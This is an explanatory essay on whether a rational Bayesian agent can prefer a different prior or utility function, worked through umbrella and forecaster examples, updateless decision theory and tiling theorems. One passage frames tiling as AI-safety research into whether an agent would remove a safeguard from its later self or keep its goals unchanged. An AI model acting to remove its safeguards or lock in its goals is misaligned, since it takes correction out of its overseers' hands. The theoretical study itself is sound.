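# Can a rational agent prefer a different prior or a different utility function?

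## Priors, utility functions and what it means to prefer another

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory describes the agent with a probability function, which expresses how confident it is in each way the world might be, and a utility function, which expresses how much it wants each outcome. Philosophers call an agent Bayesian if its degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and it revises them on new evidence by a rule called conditioning.

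A Bayesian agent judges everything with its prior and its utility function, and it can also ask whether different ones would serve it better. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Abram Demski (2021) argued that the agent need not prefer its own functions, though it can seem certain to, since it must answer using its present probabilities and wants. Demski meant the post as a companion to an earlier one, *Radical Probabilism*, which explained how to move beyond the traditional Bayesian view. *Reflective Bayesianism* describes what a traditional Bayesian might believe, so that readers can recognise the assumptions behind that view.

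### Probabilities, utilities and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the following example. A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and she gives rain a probability of 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome she assigns a utility of 5. If she leaves it, she either gets wet in the rain, with utility 0, or stays dry with her hands free, with utility 10.

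The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

These utilities measure preference, which need not be selfish, and they need not stand for pleasure. The numbers get their meaning from the agent's attitude to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's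 to Cardiff's. The same preferences can be represented by setting Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, or by setting them at 1, 4 and 5.

It follows that some changes of utility function leave an agent's preferences unchanged. If the walker multiplied all her utilities by four and added one, she would make every choice exactly as before. But suppose she instead assigned 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet and 8 to walking dry and unburdened. She would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would now have expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she would leave it at home. Her preferences have changed because carrying the umbrella used to sit halfway between her worst outcome and her best, and now sits only a third of the way up. She cannot decide which function is better by comparing how much utility each would give her, because the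 two scales share no unit and no zero point. She has to compare the lives she would lead under each, and for that she needs some standard of value.

So far the walker has learned nothing new. Suppose that she can look at the sky before she leaves, and that she begins with these probabilities, which still add up to 0.6 for rain:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dark sky | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clear sky | 0.1 | 0.3 |

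She looks up and sees a clear sky. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, breaks conditioning into steps she can follow. She first sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, which here means the whole row for a dark sky. Then she scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Rain goes from 0.1 to 0.25 and dry weather from 0.3 to 0.75, so dry weather is still three times as likely as rain. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7.5, and she leaves it. Had the sky been dark, the probability of rain would have risen to about 0.83, and she would have taken it.

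A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does after each possible observation. The walker has four policies to choose from. Under her starting probabilities, taking the umbrella only when the sky is dark has an expected utility of 6, always taking it has 5, never taking it has 4, and taking it only when the sky is clear has 3.

### Two senses of "prior"

The table above is the walker's prior, but philosophers use that word in two senses, which Ye distinguishes in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*. In the first sense, a prior is the confidence someone holds just before a given piece of evidence arrives. The walker was 60 per cent confident of rain before she looked up, and she cannot change that now. In the second sense, a prior is a hypothetical probability function that serves as the agent's standard for interpreting evidence. Her actual confidence at any moment comes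 from conditioning that function on what she has observed. This standard can change, so the question of whether an agent could want another prior makes sense only for this kind of prior.

Suppose a second walker grew up where bright mornings bring afternoon storms. She gives probability 0.2 to a dark sky with rain, 0.3 to a dark sky without rain, 0.4 to a clear sky with rain and 0.1 to a clear sky without rain. Before dawn, both walkers give rain a probability of 0.6. After a clear sunrise, the first gives it 0.25 and the second 0.8. If the first walker came to think at noon that she had the link between sky and rain backwards, and adopted the second walker's probabilities, her confidence in rain would jump from 0.25 to 0.8 without any new observation. This is what Ye means by changing priors without new evidence. A widely held norm forbids it, but Ye argues that the norm has exceptions.

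In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham calls the standing function an "ur-prior" and states the rule that an agent's credences, or degrees of confidence, should equal her ur-prior conditional on her current evidence. One advantage of this rule is that an earlier miscalculation doesn't affect later credences. Suppose the walker sees the clear sky, miscalculates and arrives at a credence of 0.5. If she then notices the barometer falling and conditions her latest credences on that, she carries the mistake forward. She can avoid this by conditioning her ur-prior on the sky and the barometer together.

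Philosophers disagree about what an ur-prior is. Meacham considers three candidates: the agent's starting credences, any function that fits her credences and evidence over time, and her evidential standards. An agent who had always existed would have no starting credences, and for any other agent they are facts about the past. More than one function may fit an agent's credences and evidence. Of the three, evidential standards are what an agent could most naturally hold, doubt and revise, so "prior" will mean evidential standards from here on.

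The laws of probability allow such standards to differ widely. In Lin's example, someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on her prior, conditioning on that evidence can make her more or less confident that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is reason not to. A subjective Bayesian therefore has no objection to either walker's prior, though this leaves open whether a walker could object to her own.

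### Four things that preferring another function may mean

The usual view of rational agents treats priors and utility functions differently. The dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* presents this view before questioning it. In its account, beliefs respond to evidence while values mostly stay fixed, and a rational agent should want to keep its preferences because most changes to them would leave its current preferences less satisfied. One of the two speakers rejects the division and holds that beliefs and values are the same type of thing. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory offers some support for caution about the division, because its permitted rescalings act on probabilities and utilities jointly, so an agent's preferences need not determine a unique probability function. In most of the cases below, though, belief and value are easy enough to tell apart, and the difficulty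 is in saying what "prefer" means.

In the most demanding sense, an agent prefers another function if it would swap its own for that one now, if it could. Much then depends on how the agent identifies the alternative. The walker may have the complete second table in front of her, or she may know the alternative only by description, as "whatever the weather service believes". In Demski's example of the second case, an agent faces a task that involves factoring large numbers. It does not know the factors, but it can want to replace its beliefs with those of a program that works them out.

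Preferring that someone else decide is a weaker condition than preferring to have their utility function. Suppose the walker must either pack tonight, before she can see the morning sky, or leave the packing to a friend who will be up at dawn. The friend shares her prior but has the altered utilities, 4, 2 and 8. Under a dark sky, taking the umbrella is worth 4 to the friend and leaving it is worth 3, so the friend would pack it. Under a clear sky, the values are 4 and 6.5, so the friend would leave it at home. That policy is worth 6 on the walker's own scale, and the best she can do tonight is 5, so she should let the friend decide. She still has no reason to want her friend's tastes. If the friend also had to pack tonight, the walker should do it herself, because the friend would leave the umbrella behind.

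Delegation can cover beliefs as well as acts. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, defines endorsing a process as a readiness to "take its conclusions for your own, if you knew them". Adopting another's verdicts because one expects them to be better informed is more usually called deference. A commenter on that post recommends a stronger relation, total trust, which is a willingness to outsource every decision to the other party, given certainty that they have the same basic preferences. The walker's trust in her friend is much weaker, since it covers one decision and holds only because their different tastes happen to lead to the same policy.

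An agent may also accept that it will change later. The walker knows tonight that by morning her confidence in rain will be either 0.25 or about 0.83. She can welcome this routine change without wanting a different prior, since both figures follow from her present one. A change of taste is different because it alters her utility function. She may expect to mind the rain less in ten years, and see nothing wrong with that, without wanting to bring the change about today. To endorse a change is to judge it, by one's present beliefs and values, acceptable or better than staying the same. This is a weaker attitude than wanting the new function now.

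Lastly, an agent can wish that it had started out with a different prior or different values. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* raised the economist Robin Hanson's work on "pre-priors", which concerns the priors an agent might have had instead, and suggested that an agent must be tempted to trade its prior for the average of those it could have been born with. But many such wishes give the agent no reason to change now. Someone caught in a downpour may wish that she had been surer of rain, but conditioning on the rain has already made her sure of it. Similarly, a woman of sixty may wish that she had grown up loving the piano and still see no point in acquiring the passion now, because the years in which she could have practiced enough to make it worthwhile have passed.

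An argument can succeed on one of these readings and fail on another. Suppose a proof shows that no agent would swap its prior for another prior whose every entry it can inspect. It could still be rational for the walker to send her friend out at dawn.

### Using a method and believing in it

Demski distinguishes simple belief in a method, which means accepting its explicit rules, from reflective belief, which means accepting whatever would justify those rules. Someone with simple belief in Bayesianism reasons by the laws of probability and updates by conditioning. The walker has simple belief when she multiplies her probabilities by her utilities and picks the larger sum. She acquires reflective belief when she also thinks, for instance, that her table matches the real frequencies of rain under dark and clear skies.

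The model for this distinction comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that an axiom system such as set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians who use set theory nevertheless believe it is consistent, and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this. Their confidence in it therefore goes beyond what it can prove. Demski's other illustration is a joke by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which says that the rules require consequentialism, good people are deontologists, and virtue ethics is what works. If this were true, a consequentialist, who judges everything by its effects, would have to recommend virtue ethics, and so would reason by one theory while endorsing another. Demski uses the term reflective consistency only when an agent endorses the system it uses.

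Reflective Bayesianism is a family of positions, because Bayesians can justify their method in several ways. The simplest position is the belief that "my prior is best". Demski doesn't claim that anyone literally holds it, but suggests that assumptions like it were implicit in discussions on LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, and made Bayesian reasoning look more self-supporting than it is. Demski uses "Bayesian" narrowly in the post, to include a commitment to changing one's beliefs only by conditioning. He considers subjective probability central to Bayesianism, and thinks a Bayesian could drop that commitment.

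Demski draws two conclusions from this. The first is that an agent can prefer a different probability function to its own, and will usually want a better-informed one. If the better-informed function is a computation the agent can run, adopting it amounts to thinking for longer. The second, more guarded conclusion is that no law of Bayesian reasoning makes an agent's own utility function the best one. Agents will tend to protect themselves against arbitrary changes in what they want (Demski cites the thought experiment of a pill that would turn Gandhi into a willing murderer), but they may welcome some changes.

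The claim about priors is stronger than the claim about values. An agent has a positive reason to want a better-informed prior, whereas rationality only permits it to welcome new values. Demski also argues for the claim about priors at much greater length, spending nearly the whole post on belief and only one four-sentence paragraph near the end on values.

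## The argument that an agent's own prior and utility function are best

The argument needs little more than the definition of a maximum. Let P be the agent's prior and U its utility function, and let π be the policy with the highest expected utility by P and U. The agent now considers a replacement with another prior, P′, and another utility function, U′. The replacement would follow whichever policy scores highest by P′ and U′, which we can call ρ. When the agent assesses both policies with its own P and U, it finds that

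EU(ρ) ≤ EU(π)

because it picked π as the highest-scoring of all the available policies, and ρ was one of them. So the agent expects to gain nothing from the exchange, whatever P′ and U′ are.

The two walkers who disagree about clear mornings have the same utilities but different priors. The first walker's best policy is to take the umbrella only under a dark sky, which is worth 6 by her table. Someone with the second walker's prior would take it only under a clear sky, which is worth 3 by the same table. By the second walker's table, taking the umbrella only under a clear sky is worth 5.5, and taking it only under a dark sky is worth 3.5. Each walker therefore has reason to keep her own prior, but neither has learned anything about who is right about the weather.

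The inequality allows ties, so it shows that the agent's prior and utility function are at least as good as any others by its own estimate, but not uniquely best. For instance, an agent loses nothing by swapping U for a rescaled version that leads to the same choices. A change of prior can be just as harmless. Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if it rains. An agent with credence 0.5 in rain expects to gain 0.1 by taking it. A replacement with credence 0.3 would expect to lose 0.1 and would decline, forgoing what the agent considers an expected gain of 0.1. But a replacement with credence 0.45 would take the bet, as the agent would, so the agent would lose nothing by the change.

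Harmless differences between priors become rarer as the agent faces more varied decisions. Suppose the price of the bet is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The replacement with credence 0.3 now declines a bet the agent would take whenever the price is between 0.3 and 0.5. That happens one time in five, and the average gain forgone is then 0.1, so the expected loss from the swap is 0.02. In general, the expected loss from switching to another credence is half the square of its distance from 0.5.

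So far the agent has fixed her policy in advance, but a Bayesian usually waits for the evidence, conditions on it and then picks the best act. In ordinary cases the two procedures agree. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a short proof, which it credits to Brown. After any given observation, the act that maximises expected utility by the conditional probabilities does at least as well, by those probabilities, as any other act. Multiplying both sides of this comparison by the prior probability of the observation, then adding up the results for all possible observations, shows that conditioning and then maximising is at least as good, by the prior, as any other way of updating. For the first walker, a dark sky has probability 0.6 and her best act is then worth 5, while a clear sky has probability 0.4 and her best act is then worth 7.5. The total is 3 + 3 = 6, the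 same as before. Adding up the cases separately makes sense only if what she does under one sky does not affect what she gets under the other.

### The parallel argument about accuracy

An agent might care about having accurate beliefs even when no bet depends on them. One common measure of inaccuracy is squared error: if an event happens, a credence of q in it has a loss of (1 − q)², and if it does not happen, the loss is q². An agent with credence 0.7 can work out what it expects to lose by reporting 0.7:

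0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Reporting 0.8 instead has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. In general, an agent with credence p expects a loss of p(1 − p) + (p − q)² from reporting q. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting p.

A measure with this feature is strictly proper, which means that when expected scores are calculated with any coherent probability function, that function has a better expected score than every other fully specified one. Some natural-looking measures are not strictly proper. If the loss were the distance between the credence and the truth value, an agent with credence 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 by reporting 1. It would have a reason to become certain of something it considers merely likely. The accuracy argument for keeping one's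 prior therefore depends on excluding such measures.

Ye credits James Joyce, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, with the main argument for excluding accuracy measures that are not strictly proper. Under such a measure, some coherent probability function does not have higher expected accuracy than every alternative, even when the expectation is calculated using that function. Anyone who held it would have grounds to give it up, whatever her evidence. But any coherent function might be the right response to some body of evidence, so a measure of accuracy should not rule one out before any evidence is in. In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace also proved the counterpart of Brown's result, showing that conditioning maximises expected epistemic utility, which is the value of one's beliefs as beliefs.

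The philosopher Allan Gibbard doubted that caring about the truth commits anyone to a strictly proper measure. Someone who scores beliefs by their plain distance from the truth also prefers to be closer to it, though that measure is not strictly proper. Gibbard thought the reason to want the credences one has is that they are useful for guiding action. The bet with an unknown price shows how this can work, since an agent that cares only about its winnings incurs a penalty proportional to the squared gap, as if it had been trying to minimise squared error. If Gibbard is right, the accuracy argument doesn't independently support the argument about policies, because its key assumption rests on the same practical considerations.

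### Immodest methods

Well before this debate, the philosopher David Lewis asked in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) how much an endorsement of this kind is worth. Lewis used "inductive method" to mean a systematic way of setting degrees of belief from evidence, which is the role a prior plays in this discussion. Anyone choosing between methods wants the most accurate one, but can only estimate which that is, and needs a method to make the estimate. Lewis compared this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader must already know which one to read in order to find out which one to read.

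Lewis called a method immodest if someone who used it to estimate the accuracy of all the competing methods would rate none above it. Even a bad method can be immodest. For example, a crystal gazer has an immodest method if she looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the word "Yes". A lack of immodesty is much more informative, because someone who trusts a method, wants accuracy, and estimates by that method that a rival is more accurate should switch to the rival. If the rival has the same defect, she should switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches an immodest method. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient for a method to deserve trust.

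The fewer methods are immodest, the more immodesty narrows the choice of method. Lewis tested this on a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap. To predict the colour of the next ball from an urn, the user of such a method adds λ imaginary balls, divided equally among the colours, to the sample drawn so far, and takes each colour's proportion of the total as its probability. If the urn may hold red and black balls and the first ball drawn is red, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of two thirds that the next ball will be red, while the method with λ = 0 gives a probability of 1.

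Using a measure of accuracy that Carnap had proposed, Lewis proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given evidence. This would solve the problem of choosing a method if the immodest value were always reasonable, but it is zero when the sample is empty or all of one colour. A method with that value is certain of the next ball's colour after seeing only one ball, which nobody should be. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, reported Stephen Spielman's remedy, which was to ignore how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty eliminates none of them.

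Strictly proper measures have the same effect on priors, since every coherent prior comes out best when judged by its own probabilities, however reckless it is. The result gives an agent no reason to think its prior was good to begin with. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski suggests that people overlook this when they treat a prior as if it gave the actual frequencies of different possible universes, a view Demski calls "multiverse frequentism". If a prior really did that, it would be best in a sense everyone had to accept, and Demski thinks an assumption like this underlies the appeal of priors built to look objective.

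### When the prior and the updated beliefs disagree

So far, the same acts have been best according to both the prior and the beliefs an agent reaches by conditioning. Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations* describes a case in which different acts are best. A traveller flips a coin to decide whether to reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. When she passes through the gate, she will lose her memory of the route, and nothing she sees on the other side will show which one she took. She can decide beforehand how confident she will then be that she came by the mountains.

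Before the toss, she should plan to be 50 per cent confident. Measured by squared error, that plan has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a plan to be certain of either route. But suppose the coin sends her by the mountains and she can revise her plan on the way. Since she now knows her route, the most accurate plan is to arrive certain that she came by the mountains. She will regret her original plan as soon as she sets out, and she knows this before she tosses the coin. Schwarz sees nothing wrong with that, since a rational decision can stop being rational when one learns more.

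Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, raises the same conflict with money at stake. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a being called Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

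An agent that conditions on the coin landing heads sees a choice between losing $10 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. The usual decision theories also recommend refusing. Causal decision theory assesses an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would indicate, and once the coin has landed heads, paying neither causes nor indicates anything good. By the agent's prior, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. The proof that conditioning is best doesn't apply here, because what the agent does on heads determines what it receives on tails.

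An agent that conditions can foresee all this before the toss. By its prior, it would do better to bind itself to pay, or to leave the decision to a replacement that will. So in this case, a different way of choosing has higher expected utility under the agent's prior than the one the agent uses.

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict by never letting go of the prior. Faced with an observation, the agent asks what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing in that situation, before it knew that the situation would arise. It therefore pays Omega without needing to bind itself. Dai gave two versions of the theory, and both calculate expected utility from the original prior:

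UDT 1.0: after observation o, do the act a that maximises E(U, given that I do a after o)

UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximises E(U, given that my policy is π)

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because an agent that picks its acts one at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent assigns probability 0.8 to pressing red in the other round, it values red at $4 and green at $2, so it may press red twice and get $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses green twice and gets $10.

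An updateless agent treats evidence in the ordinary way unless its response to one observation affects what it gets after another. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the outset, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips. Suppose that on tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11, where the expected cost equals the expected gain. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent could have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw, just as it would with a fair coin.

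### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

An agent that follows UDT already acts on the policy that is best by its prior, so it seems to have nothing to gain by changing its prior or utility function. Demski calls this argument naive in *Reflective Bayesianism* and finds several mistakes in it. An agent with limited computing power may not know what it will choose later, and might prefer to commit now to a tolerable choice rather than wait to find out. Its estimate of how well an act will turn out can also differ from the expected value its prior implies. Finally, the argument assumes that an agent can learn only by observing, though it may also learn by thinking for longer.

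In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport look for assumptions under which the conclusion does follow. They say a property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later self. Their interest comes from AI safety, since a safeguard is of limited use in a system that would prefer to remove it. They also use tiling to test theories of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in a sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails this test in some problems.

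Their proofs concern actions by which an agent fixes in advance what it will do after certain observations. Every such action has an outwardly identical counterpart that changes nothing inside the agent. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to, and later behave as the rewired robot would have. Demski and colleagues call a policy with every self-modification replaced by this kind of pretence the effective policy.

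The main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility can depend on what it does, such as walking east, but not on how it reaches its decisions or which programming language it is written in. Any proof would need some assumption of this kind, because otherwise an agent could lose utility just for staying as it is.

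The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. Every policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification and, by Policy Fairness, has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent, which is also consistent with the inequality at the start of this section.

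Demski and colleagues describe this result as "not very satisfying". An agent using UDT 1.1 settles its whole policy in a single calculation, so there is no later decision for the earlier self to trust. They want a proof of trust that works even when the agent cannot predict what its later self will do, a requirement that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean Principle. Demski remarks in *Seeking Collaborators* that it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do. Some earlier mathematical tools for reasoning about such agents gave them this foresight by letting them see the output of any computation in advance, including their own.

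UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, because the agent considers one act at a time and can be unsure about the others. The argument still needs a further assumption, Policy Coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each act in that policy is, on its own, at least as good as the agent's own act after the same observation. The case of the red and green buttons violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red will judge each green press to be worse.

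The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the act the effective policy prescribes after that observation is therefore at least as good as the self-modifying act. But the effective policy prescribes only ordinary acts, so the agent cannot have strictly preferred the modification.

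Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too. The agent trusts itself because Policy Coordination in effect assumes that it never falls into traps of its own making, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". In a third theorem, they try to base the agent's trust on its understanding of how it decides. The agent knows that UDT 1.0 will select its later acts, but not which acts those will be. This theorem needs an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which is roughly that the agent values "whichever act turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would value the best act if it knew which one that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also covers only modifications that change the response to a single observation and cause no further modifications, a restriction they call severe.

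A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of limiting this to a special class of actions with guaranteed effects. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement.

A more recent paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption that the agent has the chess-player's foresight. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its future best act by some amount, and shows that this error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. If the agent overlooks 0.05 of value in its later choices, it will prefer a modification by at most 0.05. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Its average error over all the rounds shrinks towards zero, and so does its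 average preference for modifying itself. The agent therefore no longer has to be logically omniscient, though it may still want to change itself on particular occasions.

The argument still makes one structural assumption, that the agent's act after one observation gives it no evidence about its act after another. The paper gives an example where this assumption fails. Suppose act A is worth 0.9 if the agent also responds well to a different observation and 0.2 if it doesn't, while act B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. A is better than B in both cases. But if the agent expects to respond badly to the other observation whenever it does A, and well whenever it does B, it will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. An agent can do without the assumption if it commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, though in a shrinking share of rounds, but an agent that decides only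 once cannot do this.

### Selves whose choices are correlated with different things

Even an agent that calculates perfectly may have reason to give its successor a different way of making decisions. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each build an agent to play a game in which each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build an agent that always keeps its dollar, or an updateless one that acts on her own prior and utility function. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind. She is also almost certain that two updateless agents would make the same choice, because they reason in the same way. Neither the builders nor their agents can observe what the other side has chosen.

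If Alice builds the updateless agent, it will pay. It treats paying as strong evidence that an updateless agent on Bob's side would pay too, so it values paying at about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and keeping the dollar at about nothing. But Alice follows evidential decision theory, and she believes that her choice of which agent to build is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do. If Bob's beliefs mirror hers, she can expect about $5 from his side whatever she builds, and an agent that pays costs her a dollar, so she builds the one that never pays. Finnveden concludes that such a parent wants its successor to benefit those whose decisions are correlated with the parent's own, not those whose decisions are correlated with the successor's. If each side could see what the other had built, Alice would do much better with the updateless agent.

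The same difficulty can arise between an updateless agent and its later self. Under the agent's prior, the later self's decision may be correlated with facts that the earlier self's decision is not, and the earlier self will then see no benefit in letting the later self act on those correlations. The fairness assumptions of the tiling theorems exclude such cases. In Alice's game, an updateless agent that kept its dollar would behave exactly like the agent built to keep it. But the updateless agent's choice would be evidence that Bob's agent also kept its dollar, so Alice would assign different expected utilities to the updateless agent and the agent built to keep the dollar.

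The two kinds of agent in Alice's game differ in value only because one reasons like Bob's agent. One could insist that only behaviour should matter and call this as unfair as a penalty for being written in the wrong programming language, but nobody in the game is punishing anyone. Such a difference could easily arise elsewhere, since the people whose decisions resemble an agent's decision now may not be the people whose decisions resemble that of its much-changed successor in a thousand years. Finnveden's case makes Policy Fairness look like a substantial claim about the world, though it doesn't refute the theorems.

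### Four premises

The argument that an agent's own prior and utility function are best therefore needs four premises:

1. The agent can specify the rival function in full. When we compared credences of 0.7 and 0.8, the rival credence was a fixed number that stayed the same whether or not the event happened. The calculation does not cover a rival that the agent knows only as "whatever the forecaster believes", because the forecaster may give a higher number in just those cases where the event is going to happen.

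2. The agent can compute everything that its prior implies, and its prior leaves out no hypothesis that matters. An agent that cannot factor a large number has more to learn from its prior than it has yet worked out. An agent that considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time, has no way of becoming confident that the coin is fair, however often it watches the coin land.

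3. Only the agent's policy affects outcomes. Its prior and utility function must make no difference except through the acts they lead it to choose. Alice's game breaks this premise, and so, as Ye argues, can an agent that would gather more evidence if it held a different prior.

4. The agent knows its utility function and regards it as settled. The inequality scores both policies by U, so an agent that is unsure what it values, or suspects that some of its values are mistaken, has no agreed scale on which to compare them. Where U is settled, the argument does give the agent a reason to keep it, namely that a later self with the same goals will go on pursuing them. But this is a reason to keep U as a means to what the agent already wants, and it would apply equally to an agent with any other settled goals.

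## Trusting a better-informed probability function without knowing what it says

Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. A forecaster is about to announce a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks the two announcements equally likely. She also believes that he is calibrated, meaning that it rains on 90 per cent of the days when he announces 0.9 and on 10 per cent of the days when he announces 0.1. Using squared error, she can work out what she expects to lose by holding various credences:

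| Credence in rain | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Her own, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, whatever the forecaster announces | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41 |
| 0.1, whatever the forecaster announces | 0.41 |
| The forecaster's, whichever it is | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

The farmer would not exchange her credence for 0.9, 0.1 or any other fixed number. She would exchange it for the forecaster's, although she is certain that his will be either 0.9 or 0.1. This is consistent because 0.9 is a good credence to hold on the days when he announces it, but a poor one to hold regardless of the forecast. Adopting either number regardless of the forecast would raise her expected loss by 0.16, while following the forecaster would lower it by the same amount.

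Strict propriety applies only to fully specified rivals, and "the forecaster's credence" does not specify one. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski accepts that someone who has fully articulated another distribution should not go on thinking it better than her own. If she thinks it better, she should adopt it, or perhaps a third that is better still. The mistake is to extend this to distributions she has not articulated. Once the forecaster announces his credence, the farmer can specify it, but she no longer prefers it to her own. If he announces 0.9, she conditions on the announcement and her own credence becomes 0.9 too.

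The forecaster may only have seen more satellite pictures, in which case wanting his credence amounts to wanting his evidence. A case closer to wanting another prior has two people looking at the same sky. Suppose a visitor wakes to a clear morning in a region she doesn't know. She thinks it equally likely that clear mornings here carry a 0.25 chance of rain, as in the first walker's table, or a 0.8 chance, as in the second's, so her credence in rain is 0.525. A resident knows which it is. The visitor expects a loss of about 0.25 from her own credence and 0.17 from the resident's, so she has reason to want his way of reading the sky. But without knowing which figure is his, she expects to do worse by adopting either one than by keeping her own credence. If the resident learned to read the sky over many years, starting from a prior like hers, then she lacks only his experience and has no reason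 to object to the prior she began with.

### Why free evidence is worth having

The better-informed probability function an agent can most easily get is usually its own later one. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on all the available evidence rather than one based on part of it, if each is correct relative to its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a theorem that if making an observation doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, the expected utility of observing and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson compared a gambler who has more information with one who has less.

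The first walker's umbrella shows how the proof works. Each entry below is the probability of the sky multiplied by the expected utility of the act under that sky:

| | Dark sky | Clear sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave it | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If she has to choose without looking, she must pick a whole row, and the best row is worth 5. If she looks first, she can pick the larger entry in each column, which gives her 3 + 3 = 6. Choosing the best entry in each column can never give a smaller total than keeping to one row. In symbols, where f(j, k) is the entry for act j and observation k:

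sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes. The agent's present probabilities and utilities therefore give it a reason to prefer that its better-informed later self choose.

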